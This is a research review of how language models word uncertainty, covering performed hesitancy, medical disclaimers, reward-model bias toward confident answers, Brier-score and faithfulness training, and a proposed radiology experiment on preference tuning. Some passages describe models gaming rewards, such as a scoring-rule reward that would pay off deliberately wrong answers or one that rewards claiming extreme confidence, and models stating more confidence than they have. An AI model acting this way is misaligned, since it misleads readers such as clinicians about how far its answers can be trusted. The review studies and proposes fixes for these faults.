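Some expressions of doubt were probably never meant to separate strong claims from weak ones. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compares 75 essays by models with 75 by human experts and 75 by other people. It distinguishes markers that tie a claim to evidence or limit its strength from "performed hesitancy", which sounds doubtful but gives no reason for doubt. A closing remark that something "remains an open question" can be an example.

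The models' essays had 0.114 performed markers per sentence, about twice the rate in either human group. They had slightly fewer genuine markers than the experts' essays (0.242 against 0.283). The experts thus used about five genuine markers for each performed one, and the models about two.

The comparison is not quite fair, because the prompt told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty and the human authors did not get that instruction. Bakhshi also used a language model to do the labeling and did not check its labels against those of human coders. The result fits the idea that models perform doubt when asked, but the study didn't measure the models' confidence in what they wrote.

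Safety researchers can reward this habit unintentionally. *Cross-Platform Evaluation of Large Language Model Safety in Pediatric Consultations* (2026) counted hedges in 876 model responses and found that each additional hedge was associated with 2.4 more points on a 0-to-15 safety score. All the responses with at least two hedges referred the family to a professional, compared with 94% of the rest. Careful answers may well contain more hedges, but a developer who used the count as a target would get a model that adds two hedges to every answer, including advice that needs none.

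### The decline of medical disclaimers

Models now give fewer explicit warnings that they are not doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) gave 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They also showed the models that could read images 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 skin photographs. They counted a disclaimer when the response included a statement such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice".

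The rate of disclaimers in answers to the written questions fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. The first figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave most of its disclaimers in answers about mental health. For images, the rate reportedly fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't match the rates for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers for 68.8% of chest X-rays and about 26% of the other images. The average for the four models from 2025 is about 10%, so the rate for images seems to have halved rather than almost disappeared.

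Fewer disclaimers don't necessarily mean less calibrated hedging, because a model can add "I am not a doctor" to a diagnosis it states as certain, or omit the disclaimer and still write "probably". Sharma and colleagues counted only disclaimers. They also excluded advice to consult a physician, so the study can't show whether that vague, default advice became rarer too.

The disclaimers varied with the image, apparently according to how serious the finding was. GPT-4 Turbo attached disclaimers to 34% of mammograms overall and to 52% of those in the most suspicious category. Radiologists are most confident of finding cancer in that category, so a reader who took a disclaimer to mean the finding was doubtful would often have been wrong.

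Disclaimers are still useful because a patient may not realize that no clinician has checked the answer. A permanent notice on the screen could make this just as clear, but it couldn't replace "probably", which qualifies a specific finding.

### HealthBench and hedges that fit the question

HealthBench, a medical benchmark OpenAI released in 2025, tests whether a hedge suits the situation. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 conversations, and GPT-4.1 marks whether a response meets them.

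*InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025) shows that scoring responses with points can reward a well-placed hedge. In its example, a user asks for a definitive statement about saffron tea for mild depression. A response loses 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants, and gains 7 for discussing the trial evidence while preserving the uncertainty about the effect. A general warning to see a doctor would not earn those 7 points.

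Physicians also labeled prompts in the benchmark as having no uncertainty, uncertainty that more information could reduce, or only uncertainty that would remain because the medicine is unsettled. A good response might ask a question when information is missing, but should hedge when the medicine is unsettled.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine was unsettled, 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, and 28.0% where more information could have helped. So clinicians might rate hedges about ambiguous evidence fairly consistently, but agree less on whether a model should have hedged or asked for the patient's history.

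HealthBench's headline scores are weak evidence of whether a model's hedges carry information. In a chart from OpenAI, overall scores range from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3, two models that have since been replaced. The seven models in the chart scored between 82.6% and 92.8% on the criteria that at least two physicians had validated. Those criteria cover emergency referrals and unsafe advice as well as uncertainty (*RubricsTree*, 2026), so a model could score about 90% and still hedge badly.

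### Vagueness or overconfidence

The evidence for overconfidence is stronger than the evidence for vagueness. In Yona and colleagues' tests, models hedged only when prompted to, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still describes models' stated uncertainty as often overconfident. Most of the evidence for vagueness comes from prompts that asked for hedges or supplied a list of them, and models may hedge differently when a patient asks what an X-ray means.

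A model can also have both faults. It may state most of its doubtful answers without a hedge and, when it does hedge, use "likely" and "possible" almost interchangeably.

Models' hedges therefore carry some information, but the differences between one hedge and another are weak and vary by subject. None of these studies shows that preference tuning reduced those differences. Liu and Cohan tested only tuned models. Liu, Zong and colleagues also tested some base models on two sets of questions, and found that they used significantly fewer markers than the tuned versions, with less variety. This is the opposite of what one would expect if tuning had reduced the range of hedges, although the base models may just have been worse at following the instruction to include a marker.

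## Training methods that keep uncertainty faithful

AI companies generally want their models to express uncertainty accurately. In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to be calibrated and not to convey more or less confidence than they have. OpenAI has asked for something similar in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Versions from 2025 ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI reorganized the document in October 2026 around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

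The 2025 ranking closely matches the order in which Fein and colleagues thought reward models should score answers, but all five reward models they tested departed from that order. So a developer can have the right aim and still train a model with rewards that work against it. The aims also suit answering questions better than rewriting, where a model should convey the source's confidence rather than its own.

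### Correcting the reward model

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor answers with high confidence scores. They took about 3,000 pairs of better and worse answers and added a random confidence score to each answer, either high (7 to 10 out of 10) or low (0 to 3). Without these scores, a reward model called ArmoRM rated the better answer higher 92% of the time. This fell to 41% when the better answer had a low score and the worse one had a high score.

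When two copies of the same answer differed only in their confidence score, ArmoRM rated the high-confidence copy higher 97% of the time for the better answers, which is reasonable, but also 87% of the time for the worse ones. A model tuned with DPO, which can also serve as a reward model, had a much weaker bias. It rated the high-confidence copy higher about 60% of the time for both better and worse answers.

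The first remedy, PPO-M, trains the reward model further on such copies. (PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that developers often use for RLHF.) If R is the reward and σ is the same S-shaped function as in DPO, the reward model minimizes

loss = −ln σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − ln σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

The first term favors high confidence in better answers, and the second favors low confidence in worse ones. This training reduced another reward model's preference for confident copies of worse answers from 94% to 38%. It also reduced the preference for confident copies of better answers from 97% to 64%, so the model rewarded justified confidence less reliably.

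The second remedy, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence from the answer, has the reward model score what remains, and compares that score r̂ with a running average Δ of earlier scores. The final reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − Δ)(s − 0.5)

where s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Suppose the running average is 2. An answer that scores 3 then earns 3.8 if the model claims 90% confidence and 2.2 if it claims 10%. For an answer that scores 1, the same claims earn 0.2 and 1.8.

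Neither method requires labels for which answers are correct. The table shows the calibration error for two models, averaged over six question sets and two prompt styles.

| Training | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Ordinary PPO, with requests for confidence during training | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| PPO-M | 0.32 | 0.30 |
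| PPO-C | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Leng and colleagues' results don't really support their conclusion that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, calibration error rose in 11 of the 24 tests and fell in the other 13, partly because accuracy improved. The biased reward model did more damage when the models had to state their confidence during training, since only then could it reward them for stating high confidence. The error then rose in 15 of the 24 tests.

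The remedies seem to have improved calibration mainly by making the models less confident about everything. The confidence scores didn't help a reader tell right answers from wrong ones any better than before PPO. Both before PPO and after either remedy, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one about 56% of the time.

In PPO-C, the reward is linear in the model's stated confidence, so the best claim is always either complete confidence or none. When an answer is likely to score above average, claiming 100% earns more than claiming 70%. The reward model's scores determine what counts as above average, so a fluent wrong answer can still earn a bonus for confidence.

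CDPO, a version for DPO, did better. It adds the same comparisons between high and low confidence to DPO's loss, so it changes what the model learns to prefer, whereas bounded DPO only limits how much influence each preference has. In a Mistral model already trained with DPO, CDPO reduced the average calibration error from 0.36 to 0.22 and raised the 56% figure to 63%. However, ordinary DPO on the same additional data reduced the error to 0.28, so more than half of the improvement may have come from the extra training.

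All of these experiments used a number placed after the answer, so they don't show whether a corrected reward model would also stop penalizing "possible" in the middle of a sentence.

### Scoring confidence against the truth

When developers know the correct answers, they can reward accurate confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to give an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, with the reward

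R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². This is highest when q equals p, meaning the stated confidence matches the actual chance of being right. The average reward is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With ordinary right-or-wrong grading, the model in the example would average 0.70 whatever confidence it stated.

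The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that honest confidence gives the best expected score. But a reward that used only a proper scoring rule could encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Without the first c in the formula, the honest model in the example would average −0.21, while an absurd answer given with zero confidence would score a perfect 0. Damani and colleagues see this risk in earlier methods that score only confidence, including *Rewarding Doubt* (Stangel and colleagues, 2025), which uses a clipped logarithmic score.

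Adding a reward for correctness does not solve the problem if the logarithmic score is unclipped, because the penalties have no upper limit. A model with a 50% chance of being right would average 0.5 for correctness but lose 0.69 on the logarithmic score, leaving it worse off than the model with the absurd answer. The same is true for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1.

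Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The table compares their method with ordinary training on checkable answers. "Separation" is how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with 50% expected by chance.

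| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Separation | Accuracy, six other datasets | Calibration error, six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier reward almost eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. Unlike PPO-M and PPO-C, it also made the confidence scores much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Most of the improvement came from the change in the reward, since asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

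The results on other datasets are less impressive. An error of 0.21 is still large, and the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several contradictory answers. In a version trained on mathematics, a short round of supervised fine-tuning on examples of careful uncertainty analysis improved calibration further but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

A hospital could use this kind of reward to train a model that reads X-rays if it could check each reading against a later CT scan or a final diagnosis. The reward would be wrong for a model that rewrites reports, because it would favor correcting a radiologist's "likely edema" over preserving it.

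### Matching words to the model's own confidence

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning (FUT), which Eikema and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to express its confidence in words. The researchers sample several of the model's answers to a question, measure how often the answers agree, insert hedges that match the level of agreement, and train the model on the hedged answers. MetaFaith, by contrast, uses prompts and requires no training.

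*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) splits the problem into two stages. The model first learns to attach an accurate confidence score to each sentence. A second model then replaces the scores with hedges.

In the first stage, the model writes 32 answers to each question. The researchers estimate the model's real confidence in a sentence from how many of the other answers are consistent with that sentence. The reward is higher when the model's stated confidence score is close to this estimate, and it also includes terms for correct answers and for calibration against the truth.

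The "metacognitive feedback" in the title is an additional step. The model predicts what share of its confidence scores were faithful, which here means within 0.10 of the estimate. If F_pred is its prediction and F_gold is the actual share, the researchers calculate

Z = 1 − (F_pred − F_gold)²

Reinforcement learning of this kind makes an answer more likely if it earns more reward than its group's average. When an answer is more faithful than average, the researchers multiply the faithfulness part of that advantage by 1 + Z, where Z is higher the closer the model's prediction of its own faithfulness is to the measured value, F_gold. Suppose three of an answer's four scores are faithful, so F_gold is 0.75. A prediction of 0.95 gives a multiplier of 1.96, and a prediction of 0.25 gives 1.75. Because the multiplier applies only to answers that are more faithful than average, an accurate prediction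 can't make up for an unfaithful answer.

The table shows average results on ten datasets, most of them question answering. The faithfulness score is a revised version of the one Yona and colleagues introduced, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Qwen3 8B: faithfulness | Qwen3 8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
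| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| FUT | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Reinforcement learning without the feedback | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| With metacognitive feedback, as scores | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| With metacognitive feedback, as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

The two simpler methods helped only modestly. The MetaFaith prompt also lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and FUT lowered Qwen's by 17. FUT worked best on questions like those in its training data, and its fixed sentence templates made longer answers repetitive. Human annotators preferred the newer method's hedges to FUT's about 96% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context.

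The scores of 0.82 to 0.84 are above the 0.75 that uniformly vague answers would get on the original measure. Liu and colleagues also found that stated confidence followed the estimates at every level, so vagueness probably doesn't explain the improvement.

The benefit of the feedback itself is less certain. Liu and colleagues emphasize that it improved on ordinary reinforcement learning by up to 63%, but that figure comes from Qwen, which scored lower after ordinary reinforcement learning than before it. The gain for Llama was 9%.

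They also describe the method as generalizing from a single training dataset. But before the reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the models on examples from all ten datasets, with the estimated confidence already filled in. Without this fine-tuning, Llama still averaged about 0.80, but Qwen averaged only about 0.69, little better than FUT.

All three methods measure confidence by the agreement between repeated answers. Tuned models often repeat the same wrong answer, so this training could teach a model to state the errors it repeats most consistently without hedging.

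Different measures of uncertainty also give different results. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used each of three common methods to pick the 10% of science questions on which a model was most uncertain. For any two methods, both picked only 8% to 22% of the questions that either one picked. So a hedge may be faithful by one measure but not by another. The researchers recommend checking uncertainty against known facts, as the Brier reward does.

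### Training for the reader

A hedge can match a model's confidence and still mislead the reader. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band and colleagues (2024) therefore train a model based on the conclusions a reader draws from its text. They first teach the model to include statements of confidence in passages several sentences long. A simulated reader then uses each passage to estimate the probabilities of possible answers to a related question, and the model receives a higher reward when these forecasts are accurate.

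Band and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B. Forecasts based on the trained model's passages were much better calibrated than forecasts based on passages from models trained only to be factual, with similar accuracy. The improvement carried over to tasks outside the training, which were scientific and biomedical questions and biographies.

This objective has an advantage over counting hedges or matching them to a score, because it rewards a hedge only if the hedge improves the forecast. Ending every report with "clinical correlation recommended" would earn no reward. "Cannot be excluded" would be worth keeping if readers could learn from it that the disease was unlikely but possible.

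It also makes the choice of reader very important. Suppose that 90% of patients whose reports contain "consistent with metastatic disease" do have metastases. A radiologist who reads the phrase as 90% would have an average Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. Patients in the St. Louis survey read it as little better than even, and a patient who read it as 50% would score 0.25. A model trained for patients would therefore learn to replace the phrase with something like "very probably", while training for radiologists would not reward that change.

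Both results would be correct for their readers. But the simulated reader may resemble neither group, because it is usually a language model, and models tend to interpret words such as "possible" as implying a higher probability than people do. A hospital that used this method would need to check the simulated reader against its own clinicians or patients.

### Training on radiologists' hedges

Another way to preserve a profession's hedges is to train models on them. CURV, a model that writes chest X-ray reports, learns from data that links the hedges in real reports to parts of the image. It also learns to write out its reasoning between the findings and the impression.

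Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *UR2-MLLM*, build on CURV's data to train a model that looks at the image again when it is unsure. The training has three stages:

- The model learns to find the regions that radiologists described with hedges, using about 101,000 images.
- It learns from about 1,900 written examples of reasoning. In these, a hedged sentence about a region leads to a second look at that region and then to a short comment on what it shows.
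- Reinforcement learning rewards the model for following the format, agreeing with the radiologist's disease labels, reasoning coherently, and choosing image regions that fit its comments.

The finished model agreed with radiologists' findings somewhat better than CURV did, scoring 21.5 out of 100 on one measure of agreement, compared with 19.5 for CURV. An appendix to the paper also compares hedging before and after reinforcement learning, which is rare in this field. Chen and colleagues counted hedges in the radiologists' reports and in each model version's output for the same 200 test cases. The table shows the rates per 1,000 words for two of the hedges.

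| Source of the text | "appears" | "suggestive of" |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 2.03 | 0.49 |
| Model after supervised fine-tuning | 4.34 | 2.17 |
| Model after reinforcement learning | 8.11 | 4.74 |
| Model after reinforcement learning without the reward for image regions | 6.65 | 2.77 |

After supervised fine-tuning, the model used both phrases far more than radiologists did, and reinforcement learning then roughly doubled the rates. "Possible" also rose during fine-tuning, from 0.41 to 1.89. Radiologists' most common hedge was "likely", at 2.69 per 1,000 words, while every version of the model used "appears" most.

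The fully trained model relied heavily on a few hedges and used others, such as "could" and "possibly", sparingly. The version without the reward for image regions used a wider range of hedges, but it also overused them. It wrote "possibly" 1.26 times per 1,000 words, compared with 0.33 for radiologists.

This is the opposite of the erosion that critics of preference tuning expect, and raters can't have caused it because all the rewards were automatic. It looks more like sharpening, in which a model uses its most common wording even more often and makes fewer fine distinctions.

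Part of the cause was how the researchers prepared the reasoning examples. They had a language model rewrite sentences to include one of 12 approved hedges, such as "may", "appears" or "suggestive of". If the model failed twice, a program inserted "may". The list omits "cannot exclude" and "or", which were both common in the chest X-ray reports that Rabaey and colleagues studied.

The reward for image regions may have encouraged hedging by accident. The model can earn it only by taking a second look, and in the training examples a hedged sentence comes before every second look. After reinforcement learning, the model took a second look in 51.6% of cases, up from 25.5%, although only 35% of cases needed one. Without this reward, the model used "appears" and "suggestive of" less often.

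The paper doesn't specify whether its hedge counts cover only the finished report or also the reasoning in the model's output, where the training data had added hedges. If they include the reasoning, some of the excess hedges may never reach the clinician.

There is little evidence that the added hedges are in the right places. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well the hedges in the model's reasoning for 50 reports suited the evidence. The average rating rose from 2.38 to 2.56 out of 5 after reinforcement learning, which could easily be chance. In an example they present as a success, the model's reasoning describes a mass that "appears to be consistent with a tumor", but neither the radiologist's report nor the model's final report mentions a mass.

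### A profession's scale or a generic one

None of the general methods was designed to preserve a particular profession's certainty scale. The corrected reward models and the Brier reward work with numbers, so someone still has to choose the words that express them. FUT trains the model to use specific hedges, so a hospital with different conventions would have to retrain the model.

The two-stage method of Liu and colleagues is the most adaptable. By default, it converts confidence scores to hedges with a general mapping based on how people understand the hedges. But the model that inserts the hedges can also take instructions about the audience and the conventions of the field. For a confidence of 75%, it could write "suspicious for" at Memorial Sloan Kettering and "likely" in a US intelligence report, without retraining. A hospital could also adjust the mapping for each disease with the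 kind of replacement table that Wang and colleagues calculated for radiologists. So far, researchers have tested the method on general questions but not with a published medical scale.

A better mapping can't make up for confidence scores that don't distinguish between cases. A five-level scale is useful only if the model can sort findings into five groups with different rates of disease. Liu and Cohan's results are somewhat encouraging. When they plotted the average confidence behind each hedge, larger models tended to have several distinct clusters, while smaller ones had one main cluster, although the larger models' clusters were close together.

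They also found that the same hedge usually went with lower confidence on datasets where the model was less accurate. The correlation between a hedge's average confidence and the model's accuracy was 0.63 for GPT-5, but only 0.07 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A model like GPT-5 may therefore use "likely" to mean "likely for this kind of question". If it learned its hedges on trivia and then read X-rays, a clinician would have to learn from experience what those hedges now meant.

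Rewriting needs its own training objective. Instructions to preserve the source's certainty helped only partly in Belem and colleagues' tests on scientific text. Developers could instead train a model with a reward that falls whenever a finding becomes more or less certain than in the original. They would have to score each finding separately, because if the reward depended on average certainty across the report, a model could strengthen "possible pneumonia", weaken "likely edema" and still receive the full reward.

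## How to test whether a hedging convention survives tuning

No published study seems to have compared how one model rewrites the same reports just before and just after preference tuning while also varying the preference data. The experiment proposed here would do this, mostly with methods researchers have already used for other purposes.

Researchers would take one model after supervised fine-tuning and tune one copy on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs in which hedges don't predict which answer is preferred. They would then compare how the copies word the same radiology findings. If a dislike of hedges in the data erodes the convention, the first copy should lose some of its professional hedging and the second should lose less.

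### One model, several sets of preferences

The closest template for this test is a study of dialect. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) asked why chat models reply in Standard English to people who write in other varieties. They followed ten open models through each training stage, then reran DPO from the fine-tuned version of a small model, OLMo-2-1B, using different preference pairs. Swapping the data is practical, since *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) tuned the same version on five existing preference datasets and three new mixtures.

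A model with one billion parameters may garble radiology findings, so OLMo-2-1B is better suited to a pilot. The main experiment could use the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers have released the base, fine-tuned, preference-tuned and final versions. It needs at least three sets of preference data:

- **Ordinary pairs** are the ones the developers used.
- **Balanced pairs** are the same pairs, edited so that each hedge is as common in chosen answers as in rejected ones.
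- **Radiologists' pairs** are rewritten reports between which radiologists have chosen.

The ordinary preference pairs for Olmo 3 involve no human raters. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), in many pairs the chosen answer comes from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small model, while in others a GPT model judged the answers. If hedging declined after tuning on these pairs, that would point to preference tuning but not to human taste. Also tuning on a set of human choices, such as HH-RLHF, would test both.

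Researchers could balance the pairs by including each pair whose answers differ in a hedge twice, once with the hedge in the chosen answer and once with it in the rejected answer. In the worked example of DPO, hedging stayed at its starting rate when raters picked the hedged answer half the time. The balance has to hold for each phrase separately, or "I'm not sure" in rejected answers could cancel out "possible" in chosen ones.

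Length needs the same check. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a control dataset whose chosen answers were meant to differ from the rejected ones in politeness, but were also 29% longer and had 37% more hedges. After a reward model was trained on this dataset, the rank correlation between its preferences and differences in hedging rose from 0.07 to 0.26.

The pairs of answers that radiologists judge would differ from ordinary pairs in subject as well as in who judged them. Lay raters should therefore judge the same pairs, and researchers should tune another copy of the model on the lay raters' choices. Some of these judgments require expertise, however. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), crowd workers judged answers for length and jargon, but three of the researchers judged vagueness because the questions often required specialist knowledge.

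Hospitals may already have suitable preference pairs. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, compared AI drafts of outpatient notes with the versions clinicians signed. In the passages that clinicians reworded, 4,803 note sections went from no hedges to at least one, and 3,135 lost all of theirs. A developer could treat the signed wording as the chosen answer. However, clinicians may have added a hedge because they knew something about the patient that the draft left out, so these pairs would not measure preferences about wording alone.

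The experiment also needs a positive control, a dataset that regularly favors unhedged answers over hedged ones. Kou and colleagues found that pairs favoring dialect had no detectable effect at 0.8% or 14% of the data but did at 33%. If a similarly large share of anti-hedging pairs left radiology hedges intact, the experiment would be too insensitive to rule out erosion.

Each dataset needs several training runs because results can vary widely between them. In four runs at the 33% dose, Kou and colleagues' measure of dialect matching rose by 0.090, 0.023, 0.030 and 0.027. The first run alone would have suggested an effect at least three times as large as any of the others did.

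Another copy of the model should receive only supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers, because imitating those answers might be enough to make a model lose hedges. Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning can have opposite effects. In tests of Olmo 3's reasoning version, more fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the same answers paired with worse ones raised it to 72.9.

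### Giving every version the same task

Each version of the model would do two tasks. In the first, it would rewrite a radiologist's sentence for another doctor or for the patient. In the second, it would draft an impression from a list of findings with probabilities, such as "opacity at the left base; pneumonia, 75%". A model can do well at rewriting by copying "likely" from the original sentence, but in the drafting task it has to choose how to word the probability.

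A base model needs examples of the task, and these can bias the result. Examples that preserve hedges could lead every version to preserve them, which would hide the erosion, while examples that drop hedges would lead every version to drop them. It is probably safest to use examples with no uncertain findings, then repeat the test with examples that preserve hedges. Every version should get the same examples. Researchers should test the tuned versions with both this plain prompt and their usual chat format, as Huang and colleagues did, to separate the effect of the format from that of the tuning.

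To control for length, researchers should track whether each finding keeps its hedge, instead of counting hedges per 1,000 words, and compare rewrites of similar length. Olmo 3 limited the length difference between chosen and rejected answers to 100 tokens in the conversational part of its data, and the new datasets should use the same limit.

The tuned models will also differ in accuracy. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, the small model's average on one group of benchmarks ranged from 45.9 to 49.8 depending on which of the five existing datasets it learned from. A weaker model might omit "possible" because it misunderstood the sentence. Researchers can check this by repeating the analysis on findings that every model reported with the right disease and location. The main analysis should still include all findings, because a model that omits a doubtful finding also removes the expressed uncertainty.

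### What a count or a calibration score would miss

Suppose a set of reports labels half its findings "likely" and half "possible". The "likely" findings are true 75% of the time and the "possible" ones 30%, and readers take the words to mean those probabilities. Overall, 52.5% of the findings are true.

The original reports are perfectly calibrated, so their calibration error is 0. Resolution is the average squared distance between each phrase's true rate and the overall rate:

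resolution = 0.5 × (0.75 − 0.525)² + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.525)² = 0.051

One rewriter writes "likely" for every finding. This puts all the findings in one group, with a stated probability of 75% and a true rate of 52.5%, so the calibration error is 0.75 − 0.525 = 0.225. Another rewriter uses "may" for every finding, which readers take as 50%, so its calibration error is only 0.525 − 0.50 = 0.025. In both cases, the group's true rate equals the overall rate, so resolution is (0.525 − 0.525)² = 0.

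| Wording | Hedges per finding | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.199 |
| "Likely" throughout | 1 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.300 |
| "May" throughout | 1 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.250 |
| "Likely" and "possible" swapped | 1 | 0.450 | 0.051 | 0.401 |

Counting hedges doesn't distinguish between these cases. Using "may" throughout produces little calibration error, even though readers can no longer tell the two groups of patients apart. Resolution stays at 0.051 when a rewriter swaps the two phrases, so it doesn't detect the swap. Researchers therefore need both measures. The Brier score combines them, and a lower score is better.

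The loss matters for treatment. In a hypothetical group of 200 patients, half have reports of "likely" pneumonia and half have reports of "possible" pneumonia. Their doctor gives antibiotics for "likely" and orders a CT scan for anything weaker. With the original reports, 100 patients get antibiotics, 25 of them needlessly, and the other 100 get a scan. If every report used "likely", all 200 would get antibiotics, 95 of them needlessly. If every report used "may", all 200 would get a scan, delaying treatment for the 75 patients with pneumonia who would otherwise have had antibiotics at once.

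Real models are rarely this consistent, but even a partial change can remove much of the information. If a rewriter randomly turned 30% of the "possible" findings into "likely", 85% of all findings would keep their original phrase. Resolution would still fall by almost half, to 0.027, while the calibration error would be only about 0.07.

Small samples can inflate resolution because chance alone creates some differences between phrases. A model that assigned ten phrases at random to 200 findings would have an apparent resolution of about 0.011. To correct for this, researchers can shuffle the outcomes many times, recalculate resolution each time, and subtract the average from the original result.

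### Tracking each phrase

A transition table needs a row for each original phrase and a column for each phrase that could replace it, plus columns for plain statements and dropped findings. Unlike a single rate of certainty distortion, this table would distinguish a model that turns "possible" into "likely" from one that turns it into a plain statement.

Zhou, Guo and colleagues compiled part of such a table for clinicians' edits. The most common replacement was "likely" with "possibly", which occurred 71 times. The study's measure of direction probably missed this change, because reviewers had labeled each of 536 terms only as making text more certain, less certain or neither. They labeled "likely" as less certain, and if they labeled "possibly" the same way, as seems almost certain, the edit counted as no change.

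The table therefore needs a graded scale. Rabaey and colleagues' ranking of chest X-ray phrases could serve as one, since the six doctors who checked it agreed well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.72). Scoring the study's 2,066 tentative findings cost $92, so scoring 20 model versions' rewrites of them would cost roughly $1,800.

That number of findings should be enough to detect fairly small effects. If one version made 20% of findings more certain and another 15%, and their errors were unrelated, about 900 findings would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The test would actually need somewhat more, because findings from the same report are not independent.

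Automatic tools can do much of the reading, but each has limits. Human ratings support the judge that Belem and colleagues used only for science sentences that make the same claim. That judge and the one that picked some of Olmo 3's preference pairs are both GPT models, so it might share the preferences being tested. Adding a judge from another developer would reduce this risk. Researchers should also test both judges on rewrites whose certainty they have deliberately changed.

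*Data-Efficient Language Model for Assessing Pulmonary Embolism Diagnostic Certainty From Radiology Reports* offers an open classifier, PECertainty, which sorts reports into definitely negative, probable and definitely positive. With ten training examples per category, it scored 0.80 on F1, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, so adapting it to other diseases might not take much labeling. But it puts "probably positive" and "probably negative" in the same category, so it could detect a change from "may represent an embolus" to "embolus", but not one from "likely" to "possible". Its test set was also small, with only six "probable" reports.

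Human annotators need written rules. The three radiologists who labeled reports for that study refined their guidelines over several rounds and agreed closely, but the lay raters who compared texts for Belem and colleagues often disagreed. The tasks were different, and it is easier to agree on a few broad categories than on small differences in certainty. Even so, it makes sense to have radiologists place each phrase on a printed scale and to use lay raters only for text meant for patients.

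### Checking the wording against patients and doctors

Measuring resolution requires knowing which findings were true. The best available example to follow is the set of paired X-ray and CT reports that Wang and colleagues assembled, but CT reports contain hedges too, and software makes mistakes when extracting diagnoses from them. If a random 10% of the outcomes were wrong, true rates of 75% and 30% would appear as 70% and 34%, and the measured resolution would fall from 0.051 to 0.032. These errors would affect every version of the model equally, so the versions would still be comparable, but the measured differences between them would shrink.

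Patients who get a CT soon after an X-ray are also unusual, so a second test should use a disease whose final diagnosis is more certain. Appendicitis is a good choice because surgery and follow-up confirm it or rule it out in most cases.

Privacy rules limit who can do this work. The chest X-ray reports that Rabaey and colleagues used do not come with matched CT results, so researchers would probably need a hospital partner. Olmo 3 can run on the hospital's own computers, but commercial judge models can't. To address this, Rabaey and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that complies with US health privacy law, withdrew two other companies' rights to retain the data, and ran a fourth model locally.

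The last measure is what clinicians do with the text. Each clinician would read short cases with either the original report or one of the rewrites, estimate the probability of disease, and decide whether to treat, test further or wait. No clinician should see two versions of the same case. Researchers could calculate Brier scores for the estimates and count needless treatments and missed cases.

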